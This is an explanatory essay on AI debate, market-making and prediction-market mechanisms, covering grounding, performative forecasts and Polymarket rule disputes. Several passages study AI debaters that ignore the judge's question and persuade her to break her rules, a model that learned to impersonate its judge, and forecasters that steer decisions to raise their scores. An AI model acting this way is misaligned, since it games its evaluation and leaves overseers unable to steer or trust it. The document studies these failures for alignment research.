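Suppose M predicts that 3, 5, 8 and 2 add up to 20. Adv points out that M also predicts that the first two numbers add up to 8 and the last two to 10, which makes 18. Hugh answers 18, Adv earns a reward, and M learns to predict 18.

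Hubinger proves by induction that only correct predictions are stable. For a list with one number, the only argument Hugh accepts gives the correct answer, so Adv could earn a reward by correcting any other prediction. Assume that M is right about every list shorter than *n*. For a list of *n* numbers, Adv can only cite M's predictions for the two halves, which are right because both halves are shorter than *n*. Hugh can add these predictions, so Adv can correct any wrong prediction for the whole list. Once M's predictions are stable, M gives the right sum immediately, however long the list is.

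The table shows how many additions Hugh has to check.

| Numbers in the list | Debate | Plain market making | Market making that may cite M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

The last column leaves out the training M needs to sum the halves, the quarters and so on correctly, which it can learn only from lists like them. One commenter pointed out that with a long list, M has probably made a mistake at some step, and training may then fail to reward the correct answer. If training left an independent 0.1% chance of a new error on every list, in addition to any errors from the shorter lists, M's sum for 1,024 numbers would be right only about 13% of the time. Hubinger's proof applies to the limit of unlimited training.

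### What the complexity proofs cover

Hubinger extended the argument well beyond sums in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which compares training methods by the problems they could solve in principle. He assumes that Hugh can carry out any polynomial-time computation and consult the model while doing so. A method *accesses* a class of problems if Hugh has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer all of them correctly, even if he can't verify the answers himself. The table gives some results from the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020).

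| Method | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | A computer can solve them with polynomial memory |
| Market making that may cite M | EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time |
| Market making that may cite M and use pointers | R | Some program always reaches the right answer eventually |

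Each class contains the ones above it. A pointer is a reference to a text that may be too long for Hugh to read. Shah put plain market making, which isn't on the list, at NP because Hugh has to check the whole argument himself.

The proof for R resembles the one for sums. Suppose the question is whether a program will output yes. Adv says that one step takes the program from its current state to a new one, and that M predicts yes from the new state. Hugh only has to check the one step. Each prediction depends on another that is one step closer to the end of the program, where Hugh can see the output.

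One commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems this hard, so no real system will reach the equilibrium that the proofs describe. If so, safety arguments that assume the equilibrium don't apply to anything people build. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know where perfect training would lead. That seems fair, but the proofs are then weak evidence about a model that is merely very good.

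### Support that goes in a circle

Hubinger's induction works because Hugh accepts no other kind of argument. Shah showed that M could keep making false predictions if Hugh also accepted arguments by subtraction. For example, Adv's argument for 8 − 5 = 2 could be that M predicts 2 + 5 = 8, and its argument for 2 + 5 = 8 could be that M predicts 8 − 5 = 2. Hugh can see that each equation follows from the other, but if the equations were much longer, he could not see that both are false. Training would not correct either prediction, because both match what Hugh concludes from the arguments.

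This is *circular support*, in which claims justify one another without reaching anything the assessor can check. Shah noted that a chain of people who consult one another has the same weakness. For example, the first person has to work out 100 + 100 and asks a second for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100. The third has nobody to ask and guesses 150, and the other two pass that back as their answer. A longer chain still ends in the same guess if people keep rephrasing the question this way.

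To prevent this, each claim must rest only on simpler claims, and these must eventually lead to something Hugh can check. The answers then have *grounding*. Forbidding circles isn't enough, because an arguer could defend the false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by saying that 9 − 6 = 2, defend that by saying that 10 − 7 = 2, and so on. This chain never returns to an earlier claim, but it also never reaches one Hugh can check.

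Hubinger thought that Hugh could in theory satisfy the condition for any question a computer can answer. Shah replied that Hugh couldn't do so in practice, just as he couldn't write down a perfect reward for everything he wants. But Shah thought many circles might break without Hugh's help. There are usually many ways to argue for the truth, and M would settle on a false answer only if all of them failed in the same way. For example, even if the subtraction argument is circular, Adv can show Hugh what 8 − 5 is by counting down from eight. Shah was unsure about this and wanted to see experiments.

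Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher, suggested that Hugh could listen to other arguments as long as he found arguments from simpler cases more convincing. Suppose Adv has used subtraction to convince him of a wrong sum. In the next round, Adv can earn a reward by pointing out that the last number is 12 and that M predicts 143 for the rest, for a total of 155. If Hugh knows that a partly trained M makes fewer mistakes on short lists, he should find this more convincing than an argument that cites a longer list. M would become reliable on short lists first, and correctness would "creep up" to longer ones.

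Shah doubted that Hugh could safely give other arguments any weight. For example, Adv might output the argument that it picked two of 100 numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest, and the sum is about 1,000. If the sample moves Hugh's answer at all, Adv has an incentive to present it. Hubinger answered that this incentive would disappear once M had learned that a later argument would undo the effect.

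Demski conceded that the idea is less natural outside mathematics and computing, because other fields may have no obvious simpler cases, and Shah said that this was his main point. Hugh's grants raise some questions that have simpler cases and some that don't. Who owns the forest depends on registry entries that he could read, so a price on that question can be based on them. But his views of the biologist and her field station depend on each other, and neither question is simpler. Hugh might therefore let arguers cite prices on land titles but not on whom to trust.

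### When nobody disputes a claim

Hugh treats the debaters' silence as evidence, so they don't need to cite a price. After ten rounds on the list of 1,024 numbers, he has read one number and accepted ten figures that Bob never disputed. This is reasonable only if Bob would have disputed a false figure and won. But Bob might stay silent because he knows there is an error and can't find it, as with an obfuscated argument.

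In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Demski asked what *judging instruction*, or rule for picking the winner, would justify this trust. The instruction should make honest answers win at the end of training, give useful feedback before then, and be one that a person would actually follow.

Instructing Hugh to side with whoever he thinks is right causes problems both early and late in training. Early on, both debaters make many mistakes, so he has no reason to believe their figures for the two halves, and they gain nothing by giving any. Later, the debater who answers first will usually take the best answer, leaving the other a worse one. If Hugh knows this, he will side with the first debater almost regardless of the debate that follows.

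Demski also considered a rule under which a debater loses by being the first to say something Hugh can recognise as false. He wrote a parody in which one AI says the sum is 92 without giving any support. The other says 91, made up of 50 and 41, and asks which part is wrong. The first AI refuses to answer because any further figure would give its opponent something to attack. It wins because Hugh usually trusts whoever answers first. Judges in school debates often accept any claim that nobody refutes, but Demski thought this practice would mainly reward the debater who spoke last.

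Christiano answered that Hugh should interpret silence according to how much of the debate is left. If no time is left, he makes his best guess. If *N* + 1 turns are left and nobody challenges a claim, he assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of *N* turns. The AI in the parody would then lose, because it neither challenged its opponent's support for an answer nor offered any support of its own.

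Suppose Alice's total for the 1,024 numbers is wrong and only three turns are left. Even if Bob disputes the half containing the error every time, the debate will end with 128 numbers, which are too many for Hugh to add. Bob therefore has little reason to challenge her, so his silence is weak evidence for her total. With ten turns left, his silence would be much stronger evidence, because he could have led Hugh to the false number.

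Christiano acknowledged that his assumption would be wrong early in training. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He said that how much Hugh can conclude when two answers both seem defensible is "basically the open research question." He was less worried about circular arguments, because Hugh would be very unsure about the last claim in the circle and should then be equally unsure about everything that rests on it. A debater who said "I don't know, but I suspect it's 3" would then beat one who insisted on 2.

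Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, preferred that Hugh give his honest opinion, and thought debate could be useful even if it covered only answers the debaters could explain to him in full. Demski felt much better about this version. Hugh would again have to do 1,023 additions for the long list, but the debaters would still save him the work of finding the best arguments and objections.

Barnes proposed making debaters pay to press a sub-claim. By default, Hugh trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it. Either of them can move the debate to a disputed sub-claim by giving up some of their score. Suppose each move costs one point and winning is worth 20:

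- Bob disputes Alice's correct total for the 1,024 numbers. She presses ten times, reaches a number that Hugh can read, and wins with a gain of ten points.
- Bob says that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8. Alice gives a different answer and pays nothing. If Bob doesn't press either, Hugh ignores his claim. If he does, he keeps paying until the debate runs out without reaching anything Hugh can check, and he loses.

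Shah worried that an honest debater would have to pay to expose a circular argument. Under this rule, the debater who needs the circular claim pays instead. Endless chains of support fail for the same reason. But a true answer that takes too many turns to support does no better than an unsupported false one, so Hugh will have to leave some questions undecided. The prize must also be worth more than the longest honest argument costs, or honest debaters will give up.

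Barnes and colleagues wrote up a set of debate rules. Christiano said a later version would return to the original question after the final round and eventually penalise any debater who had made an untenable claim. In the newer prover-estimator protocol, Bob has to give a probability for each sub-claim, so Hugh has to interpret Bob's silence less often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still considers it an open question under what conditions such methods have good equilibria.

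### A toy model

A simple model illustrates what happens when a price influences the verdict it is supposed to predict. Suppose traders forecast the probability *v* that Hugh will approve a grant after studying it. Let *e* be the probability that he would approve on the evidence alone, *p* the market price, and *w* the weight he gives to the price:

*v* = (1 − *w*)*e* + *wp*.

Traders can make money whenever *p* differs from *v*, so the price settles where the two are equal. Setting *v* = *p* gives

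(1 − *w*)*p* = (1 − *w*)*e*.

If *w* is 1, any price is a solution, as when Hugh copied *J*'s answers. If *w* is less than 1, the only solution is *p* = *e*.

Real verdicts also contain errors. Suppose an attractive photograph of the forest adds a constant bias *b* to the probability that Hugh approves. The price then settles at

*p* = *e* + *b*/(1 − *w*).

With *e* at 60% and a bias of two percentage points, the results are as follows:

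| Weight on the price | Price and probability of approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 100% |

If Hugh gives the price a weight of 0.9, a bias of 0.02 shifts the price by 0.2. He wouldn't discover this by comparing prices with his verdicts, because the two agree. He could avoid it by not looking at the price during audits. Traders would then be predicting verdicts that give the price no weight, and the error would return to 0.02. But he would have to do any work the price could have spared him.

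A high weight also makes temporary mistakes last longer. Suppose a false rumour moves the price, and in each later round traders set the price to the verdict that the previous price would produce. Removing at least 90% of the mistake takes four rounds at a weight of 0.5 and 22 rounds at 0.9.

Citing prices on simpler questions is less dangerous. Suppose Hugh answers ten questions, basing the first answer on evidence and each later one entirely on the answer before it. If every answer adds two points of bias, the tenth is off by 20 points. That error is large, but it can't grow further. If the first answer also depended on the tenth, each pass through the questions would add another 20 points until the price reached its maximum.

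### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The toy model assumes that traders take Hugh's verdict as given. But a single forecaster whose report he reads can choose her report partly for its effect on him. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*, and proper scoring rules weren't designed for them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event being forecast.

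*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) includes the same equation as the toy model in its numerical examples. Suppose again that the evidence supports a 60% probability and that Hugh pays up to $100 by the quadratic rule. A report of 60% would be correct on average and earn an expected $76, whatever weight he gave it. The table shows the report that would earn her the most.

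| Weight on her report | Most profitable report | Actual probability of approval | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | $76 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | about 62% | about $76.20 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | $80 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | $96 |

She gains by exaggerating because the rule pays more on average when the outcome is easier to predict. At a weight of 0.9, reporting 0% would earn her $94, only $2 less than reporting 100%, so she would care far more about making Hugh's decision predictable than about which way it went.

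Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the report with the highest expected score almost never matches the probability that results from it, unless that report is extreme. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring the two arbitrarily close, but it has to penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, used a model that includes audits and also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, though a simple class of other rules does.

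A market of many small traders does better, because none of them can influence the price much. Oesterheld and colleagues show that its price ends up close to a fixed point, a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it. But there may be several fixed points. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if they think a run is likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match readers' behaviour, a first forecast slightly above 60% climbs to 90%, and one slightly below 60% falls to 10%.

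*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which the best-scoring forecast does harm. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without this care and 20% with it. A forecaster who wants the best score predicts exactly 70%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. But a forecaster can then lie about the option she doesn't want it to choose. Suppose Hugh can fund one of two projects, which have a 50% and a 25% chance of success. With the logarithmic scoring rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69, because he funds the first project, whose outcome is harder to predict. If she says that the first has only a 20% chance, he funds the second, and her expected score rises to −0.56. Her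 false forecast is never scored, because Hugh doesn't fund the first project.

Hudson's solution is to pay each of two forecasters the difference between her score and her rival's. An easier prediction now raises both scores, so neither gains by steering Hugh towards it. If their forecasts for a project differ, he believes the more optimistic one. If both understate the better project, either could tell the truth about it, get him to fund it, and outscore her rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal chooses the option he would prefer if he knew the true probabilities. In experiments in an artificial environment with eight actions, models trained this way became more accurate about all the actions, whereas models trained in the ordinary way learned to influence the choice and became much less accurate.

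The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that a forecast can affect the outcome only by changing which option the principal chooses. If the forecasters predict what Hugh will conclude about the forest, and he reads their forecasts before he decides, the forecasts affect his conclusion directly and Hudson's guarantee doesn't apply.

### Mechanisms with no outside assessor

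In some mechanisms, *w* is 1 by design. Kleros, a service for settling disputes on the Ethereum blockchain, pays jurors for voting with the majority. The jurors' votes determine the right answer, and nobody outside checks it.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, studied how jurors would behave if they cared only about their pay. Each juror decides how much effort to put into a case, and whether to vote for the answer that seems right or for the opposite. More effort moves well-informed jurors closer to the truth and misinformed ones further from it. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that, whatever the payments are, there is always an equilibrium where nobody makes any effort. Every equilibrium that probably gives the right answer also has a mirror image, where each juror votes the other way and the group is as likely to be wrong as it was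 to be right in the original. The payments depend only on how many jurors agree, so jurors earn the same in both equilibria.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach still think such a jury can work if most jurors are well informed and begin by making an honest effort. In simulations with 100 jurors, the majority usually reached the right answer when rewards were high enough and enough jurors were well informed. When too few were well informed, high rewards made the majority reach the wrong answer more consistently. When the rewards or the initial effort were too small, the results were mostly random. The jurors' initial evidence is what ties the verdict to the facts, since the payments would support the opposite verdict equally well.

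A prediction market that pays according to its own final price has the same weakness. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results in replications of published research. The replications took too long, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so the market's accuracy isn't evidence that paying by final price works.

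*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a more careful design. Forecasters report one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for improving on the previous report, with the final report standing in for the truth. If all the forecasters repeat the same number, those paid for improvement earn nothing.

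An early forecaster might still exaggerate to mislead the last one, since this method also pays more when the last report is close to certainty. But honest reporting is an equilibrium if there are enough forecasters in between, each with new evidence. Suppose each has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. By the formula of Srinivasan and colleagues, 45 later clues are enough to bring the last report, on average, within one percentage point of what an earlier forecaster truly believes, whatever she reports. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough.

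The proof assumes that everyone reasons perfectly from the same starting beliefs and that the clues are independent of one another given the true answer. AI forecasters may be far from independent. At the correlation that Begin, Gho and colleagues measured between copies of one small model, even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to at most about 1.43 independent forecasters.

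## Arguing about the rules of the mechanism

An arguer who is losing on the evidence may still win by changing how Hugh settles the question. Suppose Alice has shown Hugh that the seller owns the forest and that the price is fair. Bob has nothing more to say about the forest, so he talks about the debate instead.

Bob might argue about what the judging instruction means. Irving and colleagues suggested that whoever said the most useful true thing should win, but this instruction doesn't mention the question. If the question is about a forest, Bob could tell Hugh that his accountant is stealing from him, and claim that this is more useful than any fact about the forest.

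Or he could accept that the instruction refers to the forest and urge Hugh to ignore it today, because catching a thief matters more than following the rules of a debate.

He could also ask Hugh to change the protocol, for example by requiring an independent survey before any purchase or by letting the opponent of a purchase speak last. In Christiano's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, any of the ten programs may suggest such changes to the main procedure, so an honest program that finds a way to manipulate it can immediately recommend a fix.

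Demski's parody of two AIs adding up a list shows how easily a debate can turn to the rules. One AI complains that its opponent is supposed to support its own total, and the opponent replies that the rules don't require this. Demski also considered hiding from the judge which AI had answered first, but realised that they might argue about that too. One AI could say that its opponent's answer looks like it was picked after seeing its own.

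### How the forest drops out

These arguments can undo the grounding of Hugh's answers even if everybody tells the truth about the forest:

1. Hugh can't check most answers himself, so he relies on the participants having a reason to be accurate.
2. That reason comes from the settlement. Forecasters and debaters earn whatever the final ruling gives them, whether or not it is right about the forest.
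3. Accuracy about the forest therefore pays only to the extent that the forest determines the ruling.
4. If participants can argue about how Hugh should settle the question, the ruling also depends on who wins that argument.
5. Participants will study, and try to influence, whatever affects the ruling most for the effort it takes.
6. Audits won't reveal the problem if Hugh has accepted the same argument by the time he conducts them, because the forecasts will match his verdicts.

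Hugh's forecasts could then agree with every verdict he gives and no longer depend on anything that anyone had checked about the forest.

An example shows how quickly the incentive to study the forest can disappear. Suppose an argument about the rules has some chance of deciding the matter, and always leads to approval when it does. Otherwise Hugh rules on the forest itself. A forecaster believes there is a 60% chance he would approve in that case, but a day of research would show her that the chance is 90%. Hugh pays her up to $100 by the quadratic rule.

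| Chance that the rules argument decides | Her forecast without research | Her forecast with research | What the research earns her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 90% | $9.00 |
| 50% | 80% | 95% | $2.25 |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | $0.09 |

In the last row, a day of research on the forest earns her nine cents. Learning about the rules argument is worth far more, because if she had never heard of it and reported 60% when the true chance was 96%, she would lose about $13.

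The fourth step is the most important, and it is a matter of degree. If arguments about the rules rarely succeed, they do little damage. The example also assumes that such an argument leads to approval whatever the forest is like. If Hugh accepted only good arguments about the rules, the ruling might be closer to what he would want on reflection.

### Suits, sales and peace deals

Traders on Polymarket have argued about rules with a lot of money at stake. In the dispute over Volodymyr Zelenskyy's jacket, both sides had seen the same photographs. Under the terms reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, the market would settle as "Yes" if authentic photographs or video showed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and "a consensus of credible reporting" would decide whether they did.

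According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, most outlets that covered Zelenskyy's appearance at the NATO summit on 24 June called his outfit a suit. Supporters of "Yes" argued that, under the rules, the question was what the media thought, so the voters' own opinions were irrelevant. Supporters of "No" said that the jacket was too stylised. They also pointed out that holders of UMA tokens, whose votes settle Polymarket's disputes, had already ruled that a similar outfit he wore in May was not a suit.

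The token holders voted three times on whether the new outfit was a suit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that between 92% and 94% of the voting power went to "No" each time, and that the market settled as "No" on 8 July.

In late June, DL News put the trading volume at just over $14 million. The final total was $242 million, and more than 57% of it came after the market should have settled, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Most of the trading thus happened after the photographs were public, when only the vote was still uncertain. In the final days "Yes" never traded above 20 cents, which Polymarket Guide attributes largely to the earlier rulings. That price forecast the vote well, but if DL News is right about the coverage, it would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance that credible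 reporters had called the outfit a suit.

UMA token holders who vote with the minority lose some of their tokens, so each has a reason to predict how the others will vote, as jurors on Kleros do. Some traders suspected large holders of rigging the result. The Defiant found no proof of this, though it noted that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million.

A 2026 case separates the facts from the rules even more clearly. In an official filing made after 31 May, the company Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. A market on whether it would sell any by 31 May still settled as "No", with 98.6% of the voting power, as The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports. The dispute was about whether a sale counted if the public could not have known about it by the deadline.

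Two weeks later, traders were arguing about whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The market's terms required a clear sign that hostilities had ended for good, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The two governments had announced a memorandum. It declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations but gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*. Losing traders also complained that the official signing took place on 17 June, two days late. The market, which had attracted $177 million in trading, settled as "Yes".

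One of the losing traders calculated that seven token holders had just over half the votes and that all seven voted "Yes". The seven probably didn't change the result, because The Block found more than 99% of the voting power behind "Yes" while voting was still open. But smaller holders who could lose tokens by disagreeing have a reason to follow the large ones. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*, points out that the contracts stayed open for trading during the dispute, so people could bet on how the arbitrators would rule.

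Some voters have bet on the markets they rule on. Barron's examined a random sample of 50 disputed markets and found that in 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and those voters always voted for the side they had bet on (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). UMA's founder replied that these votes had not changed the results. It is unclear how common this is, because a Wall Street Journal analysis found a voter with a direct stake in only about one dispute in five (reported in Finance Magnates, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*).

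Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a vote in the previous year. If a rules argument had the same chance of deciding the forest question, the forecaster's $9 of research would lose about four cents of its value. So most of Polymarket's prices are probably safe from this problem. But the risk is much greater for vague questions, and many of the questions Hugh would want help with are vague.

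### Something better than an answer

UMA's voters at least claimed to be applying the rules. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Joe Collman (2021) considers a judge who understands her instructions but has a good reason to disobey them.

In Collman's example, somebody asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice says 4. Bob describes something people could do immediately to make a global catastrophe less likely and solve many coordination problems. He also argues convincingly that, by the judge's own values, rewarding his answer would be best for the world. The judge has been instructed to select the response that best answers the question, but Collman thinks Bob would probably win.

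Collman argues that a judge who cares about consequences always also asks which decision would be best for the world. If enough depends on her decision, she will act on that question and ignore the instruction. When the debaters play perfectly, a great deal always depends on her decision, because the most valuable information they could offer is worth so much. That information will rarely have anything to do with the question she was asking them, so perfect debaters will usually ignore her question.

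Bob could say "4" first and then describe his plan. But if answers have a maximum length, answering the question leaves him less room for something more valuable. A one-character answer takes up almost no room, but explaining whether to buy a forest could take up most of it.

The judge can use Bob's plan without declaring him the winner, because she has already read it. One commenter said he would pick "4" and still be very interested in the plan. Collman replies that the judge's decision trains the debaters. He compares it to a debate about when to have lunch in a burning building, where Alice warns everyone about the fire and Bob suggests one o'clock. Few judges would pick Bob, because they want debaters to warn them about future fires too.

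The judge could also follow the rules now and ask for the valuable information later. Collman answers that delay can be harmful, and that a capable debater could persuade her of this because it is true. He adds that even a judge who puts caution first would struggle to explain why the sum of 2 and 2 is worth more than a suggestion for making the debate protocol safer. An argument for disobeying the instruction can thus become an argument for changing the protocol.

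Collman is concerned about training, though he doesn't think it would be bad to end up with a system that always provides the most useful information in the world. He expects debaters to drift away from the question as they improve, first clarifying it, then extending it, then adding other matters, and finally ignoring it. Developers could then no longer steer the training by choosing what to ask, or protect themselves by asking only questions on which they expect honest answers to win. Debaters could look for whatever appeals to the judge's biases, such as a radical plan to save the world.

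Individual claims would also be less well supported. On each turn, a debater can either support what it has already said or offer the judge something new and valuable. Collman expects debaters to favor new material fairly soon, which would fill debates with important claims that have little support. That might be fine for a suggestion that Hugh can test easily. But if nobody has a reason to check whether a plan that looks harmless really is, Hugh could act on a dangerous one.

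He considers several remedies and finds most of them weak:

- Developers could use human verdicts only for training, and show people only the results of debates decided by an AI judge that imitates them. But the human judge's verdict would still influence future answers, which was Bob's reason for wanting it.
- They could find a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences, whom Collman calls "Kant 2.0". A good enough debater might talk him out of it, and a judge this rigid might let dangerous information through.
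- A third AI could argue for following the rules. If it had an argument that usually worked, the debaters would have foreseen this and answered the question in the first place. At best it might occasionally succeed where they had expected it to fail.

One commenter argued that if rewarding answers like Bob's is a bad idea, a rational judge can work that out and refuse, so either there is no problem or the debater has manipulated her. Collman agreed that the harm depends on manipulation, but said that no human judge is immune to it. If good debaters sometimes ignore the question for good reasons, then ignoring it is no longer a warning sign, and bad exceptions can be hard to tell from good ones. Adding an overseer only means that the debater has to persuade the overseer too.

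Another commenter expected perfect debaters to exploit the judge's mental weaknesses instead of offering useful plans. Collman accepted that debate could fail in many such ways, but argued that the question would go unanswered even if the judge came to believe only true things.

Collman was more than 99% confident that this is a problem for perfect play in front of a human judge who cares about consequences. He was only about 70% confident that there is no trivial solution and that developers can't safely ignore the problem. That difference seems sensible, because the argument depends on debaters knowing better than their users what would be worth asking, and on their information being valuable enough to justify breaking the rules. Training can certainly produce models that get around a question. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a model that faced no critic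 learned to impersonate the judge. But that was a trick, whereas Collman's Bob wins by being truthful and helpful.

If Bob wins the debate with his information about the accountant, Hugh catches a thief but may not get the reliable answer about the forest that he wanted. Neither debater had much reason to be right about the forest, so Hugh should give little weight to what they said about it.

### When the rule is bad

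Sometimes Hugh would be grateful for an argument about the rules. Suppose he has told his forecasters that he will judge conservation proposals by hectares protected per dollar. For the same price, one proposal would protect 50,000 hectares of bare rock and another would protect 5,000 hectares of rainforest. The rule favours the rock, but if somebody pointed out that he had wanted to save species, he would probably change the rule within minutes.

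A mechanism that excludes this argument will accurately predict verdicts under a rule that Hugh would reject. It would miss the answer he would give on reflection, because careful thought includes thinking about how to judge. Christiano's definition of considered judgment explicitly allows for this, since Hugh may ask *J* how he should approach a question. But admitting the argument gives everyone a reason to look for arguments about the rules. The owner of the rock, for example, might have a persuasive case for counting lichens.

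Hugh would like to admit only the good arguments, but somebody has to decide which ones are good, and participants can then try to predict and influence that decision.

Legal theorists have debated a similar problem about constitutions. Suppose an amending clause says that an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the legislature supports it, and the legislature uses this clause to replace two-thirds with three-quarters. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that this is a contradiction if legal change works like a logical deduction, because the new clause denies the premise that made it valid. His solution was an unwritten rule above the clause that authorises the change and that nobody can ever amend. Peter Suber (1990), in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, objects that this avoids self-amendment instead of explaining it, and argues that a change becomes law because people accept it. Each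 answer creates a problem for Hugh. Ross's unchangeable rule would give forecasters something fixed to predict, but Hugh could never correct it. Suber's view would let him correct any rule, but arguers try to influence what people accept.

### Four remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for Hugh to ban statements about the rules, either by ignoring them or by making the arguer who offers one lose. He would still have to decide which statements the ban covers. If Bob says that Alice's survey is too old to rely on, he may be talking about the forest or about what evidence should count, and he and Alice can argue about which. Hugh may also find the ban hard to keep because, as Collman notes, people can't bind themselves in advance just by saying they will. Once Hugh has heard about the thief, he can't easily disregard what he heard.

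A ban may work better if it is built into the format. If the only possible answers are yes and no, Hugh could still pick the wrong one to reward Bob for something else, but Collman thinks this would hardly ever happen. The restriction also makes the system much less useful, because it rules out questions with no fixed list of answers. It can be unsafe when the right response is that the question rests on a misunderstanding. For example, if the only possible answer is a number of hectares, an owner can offer bare rock without the answer revealing it.

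In another format, the judge sees only one small step of the debate at a time, with perhaps 1,000 characters from each side. She might see the conclusion that she should break the rules, but not the argument for it, so she would probably keep following her instructions. Collman expects this to help, but he wouldn't count on 1,000 characters being too few for a superintelligent debater to persuade someone.

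Designers can also withhold from the debaters the facts they would need to argue about procedure. In the discussion with Demski, Kosoy suggested using four AIs to stop the judge from favouring whoever answered first. Two supply the answers after a coin toss decides which one earns more when the judge believes its answer. The other two debate the answers without knowing how the coin landed, so they can't prove to the judge which answer came from which role. This approach blocks one procedural argument at a time, and the designers have to anticipate each one.

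A separate body could rule on procedure while Hugh rules on the forest. Polymarket's rival Kalshi settles its own markets, and a spokesperson told Barron's it tries to avoid disputes by wording its contracts to cover every possible event. But traders can predict such a body as easily as they can predict a judge. Devor describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, without any new reports, the price of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5 cents, apparently because a token holder with about a tenth of the votes had announced a vote for "Yes". Polymarket then issued a clarification saying there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, the odds reversed, and the market settled as "No".

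The traders who bought at 96 cents might have been right about the conversation, but they lost because they hadn't foreseen what the company would say about its rules. A separate body does more good if it considers rules without knowing who would gain from a change, which is difficult once a dispute is under way. Hugh would also have to choose its members and set their rules in the same ten minutes a day.

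Hugh could instead let people propose any change they like, but apply changes only to later questions. Bob then can't rescue a losing case by attacking the rules, and forecasters know from the start what standard will decide their bets. The drawback is that a bad rule still applies to the current question. If the hectare rule is in force when the bare rock wins, the forecasters who predicted this deserve their money, even though Hugh now knows the rule was foolish. He can limit the damage by paying everyone under the old rule but spending his ten million dollars on the rainforest. The forecasts for that question are then of little use to him.

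People who expect to take part again still have a reason to argue for rules that favor them. An earlier ruling can be valuable, as in the suit market, where the decision about the outfit in May helped settle a much larger market in July. Delay also doesn't weaken the argument of Collman's Bob, which is already about the future, since he asks the judge to reward him now so that later debaters will be more helpful. Hugh could weaken this argument by paying separately for valuable information that he didn't ask for. He then wouldn't need to distort the debate to get more of it, but he would need time to assess what people sent him.

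The fourth remedy is to assign the audits to fresh assessors, who have not heard the argument about the rules. They would receive the original question, the instruction and the evidence about the forest. In the earlier example, where the rules argument had a 90% chance of deciding the matter, research on the forest earned the forecaster nine cents. If fresh assessors handled half of the audits, the research would earn her $2.72, and if they handled all of them, it would earn the full $9.

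This protects the incentive to study the forest, but a fresh assessor who never hears that a rule is bad will follow it. Assessors may also interpret a vague instruction differently and reach different verdicts for no good reason. Someone must also remove the arguments about the rules from the material the assessor sees, which brings back the difficulty of deciding what counts as such an argument.

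Hugh can also use fresh assessors to find out how much such arguments matter. Suppose they approve 50 out of 100 purchases, while assessors who have heard Bob's argument approve 80 of the same 100. The argument has changed about 30 verdicts, so Hugh knows that forecasters have a strong reason to pay attention to it. He can't tell from the comparison whether the argument corrected a bad rule or spoiled a good one, so he has to study the argument itself, preferably when no bet depends on his conclusion.

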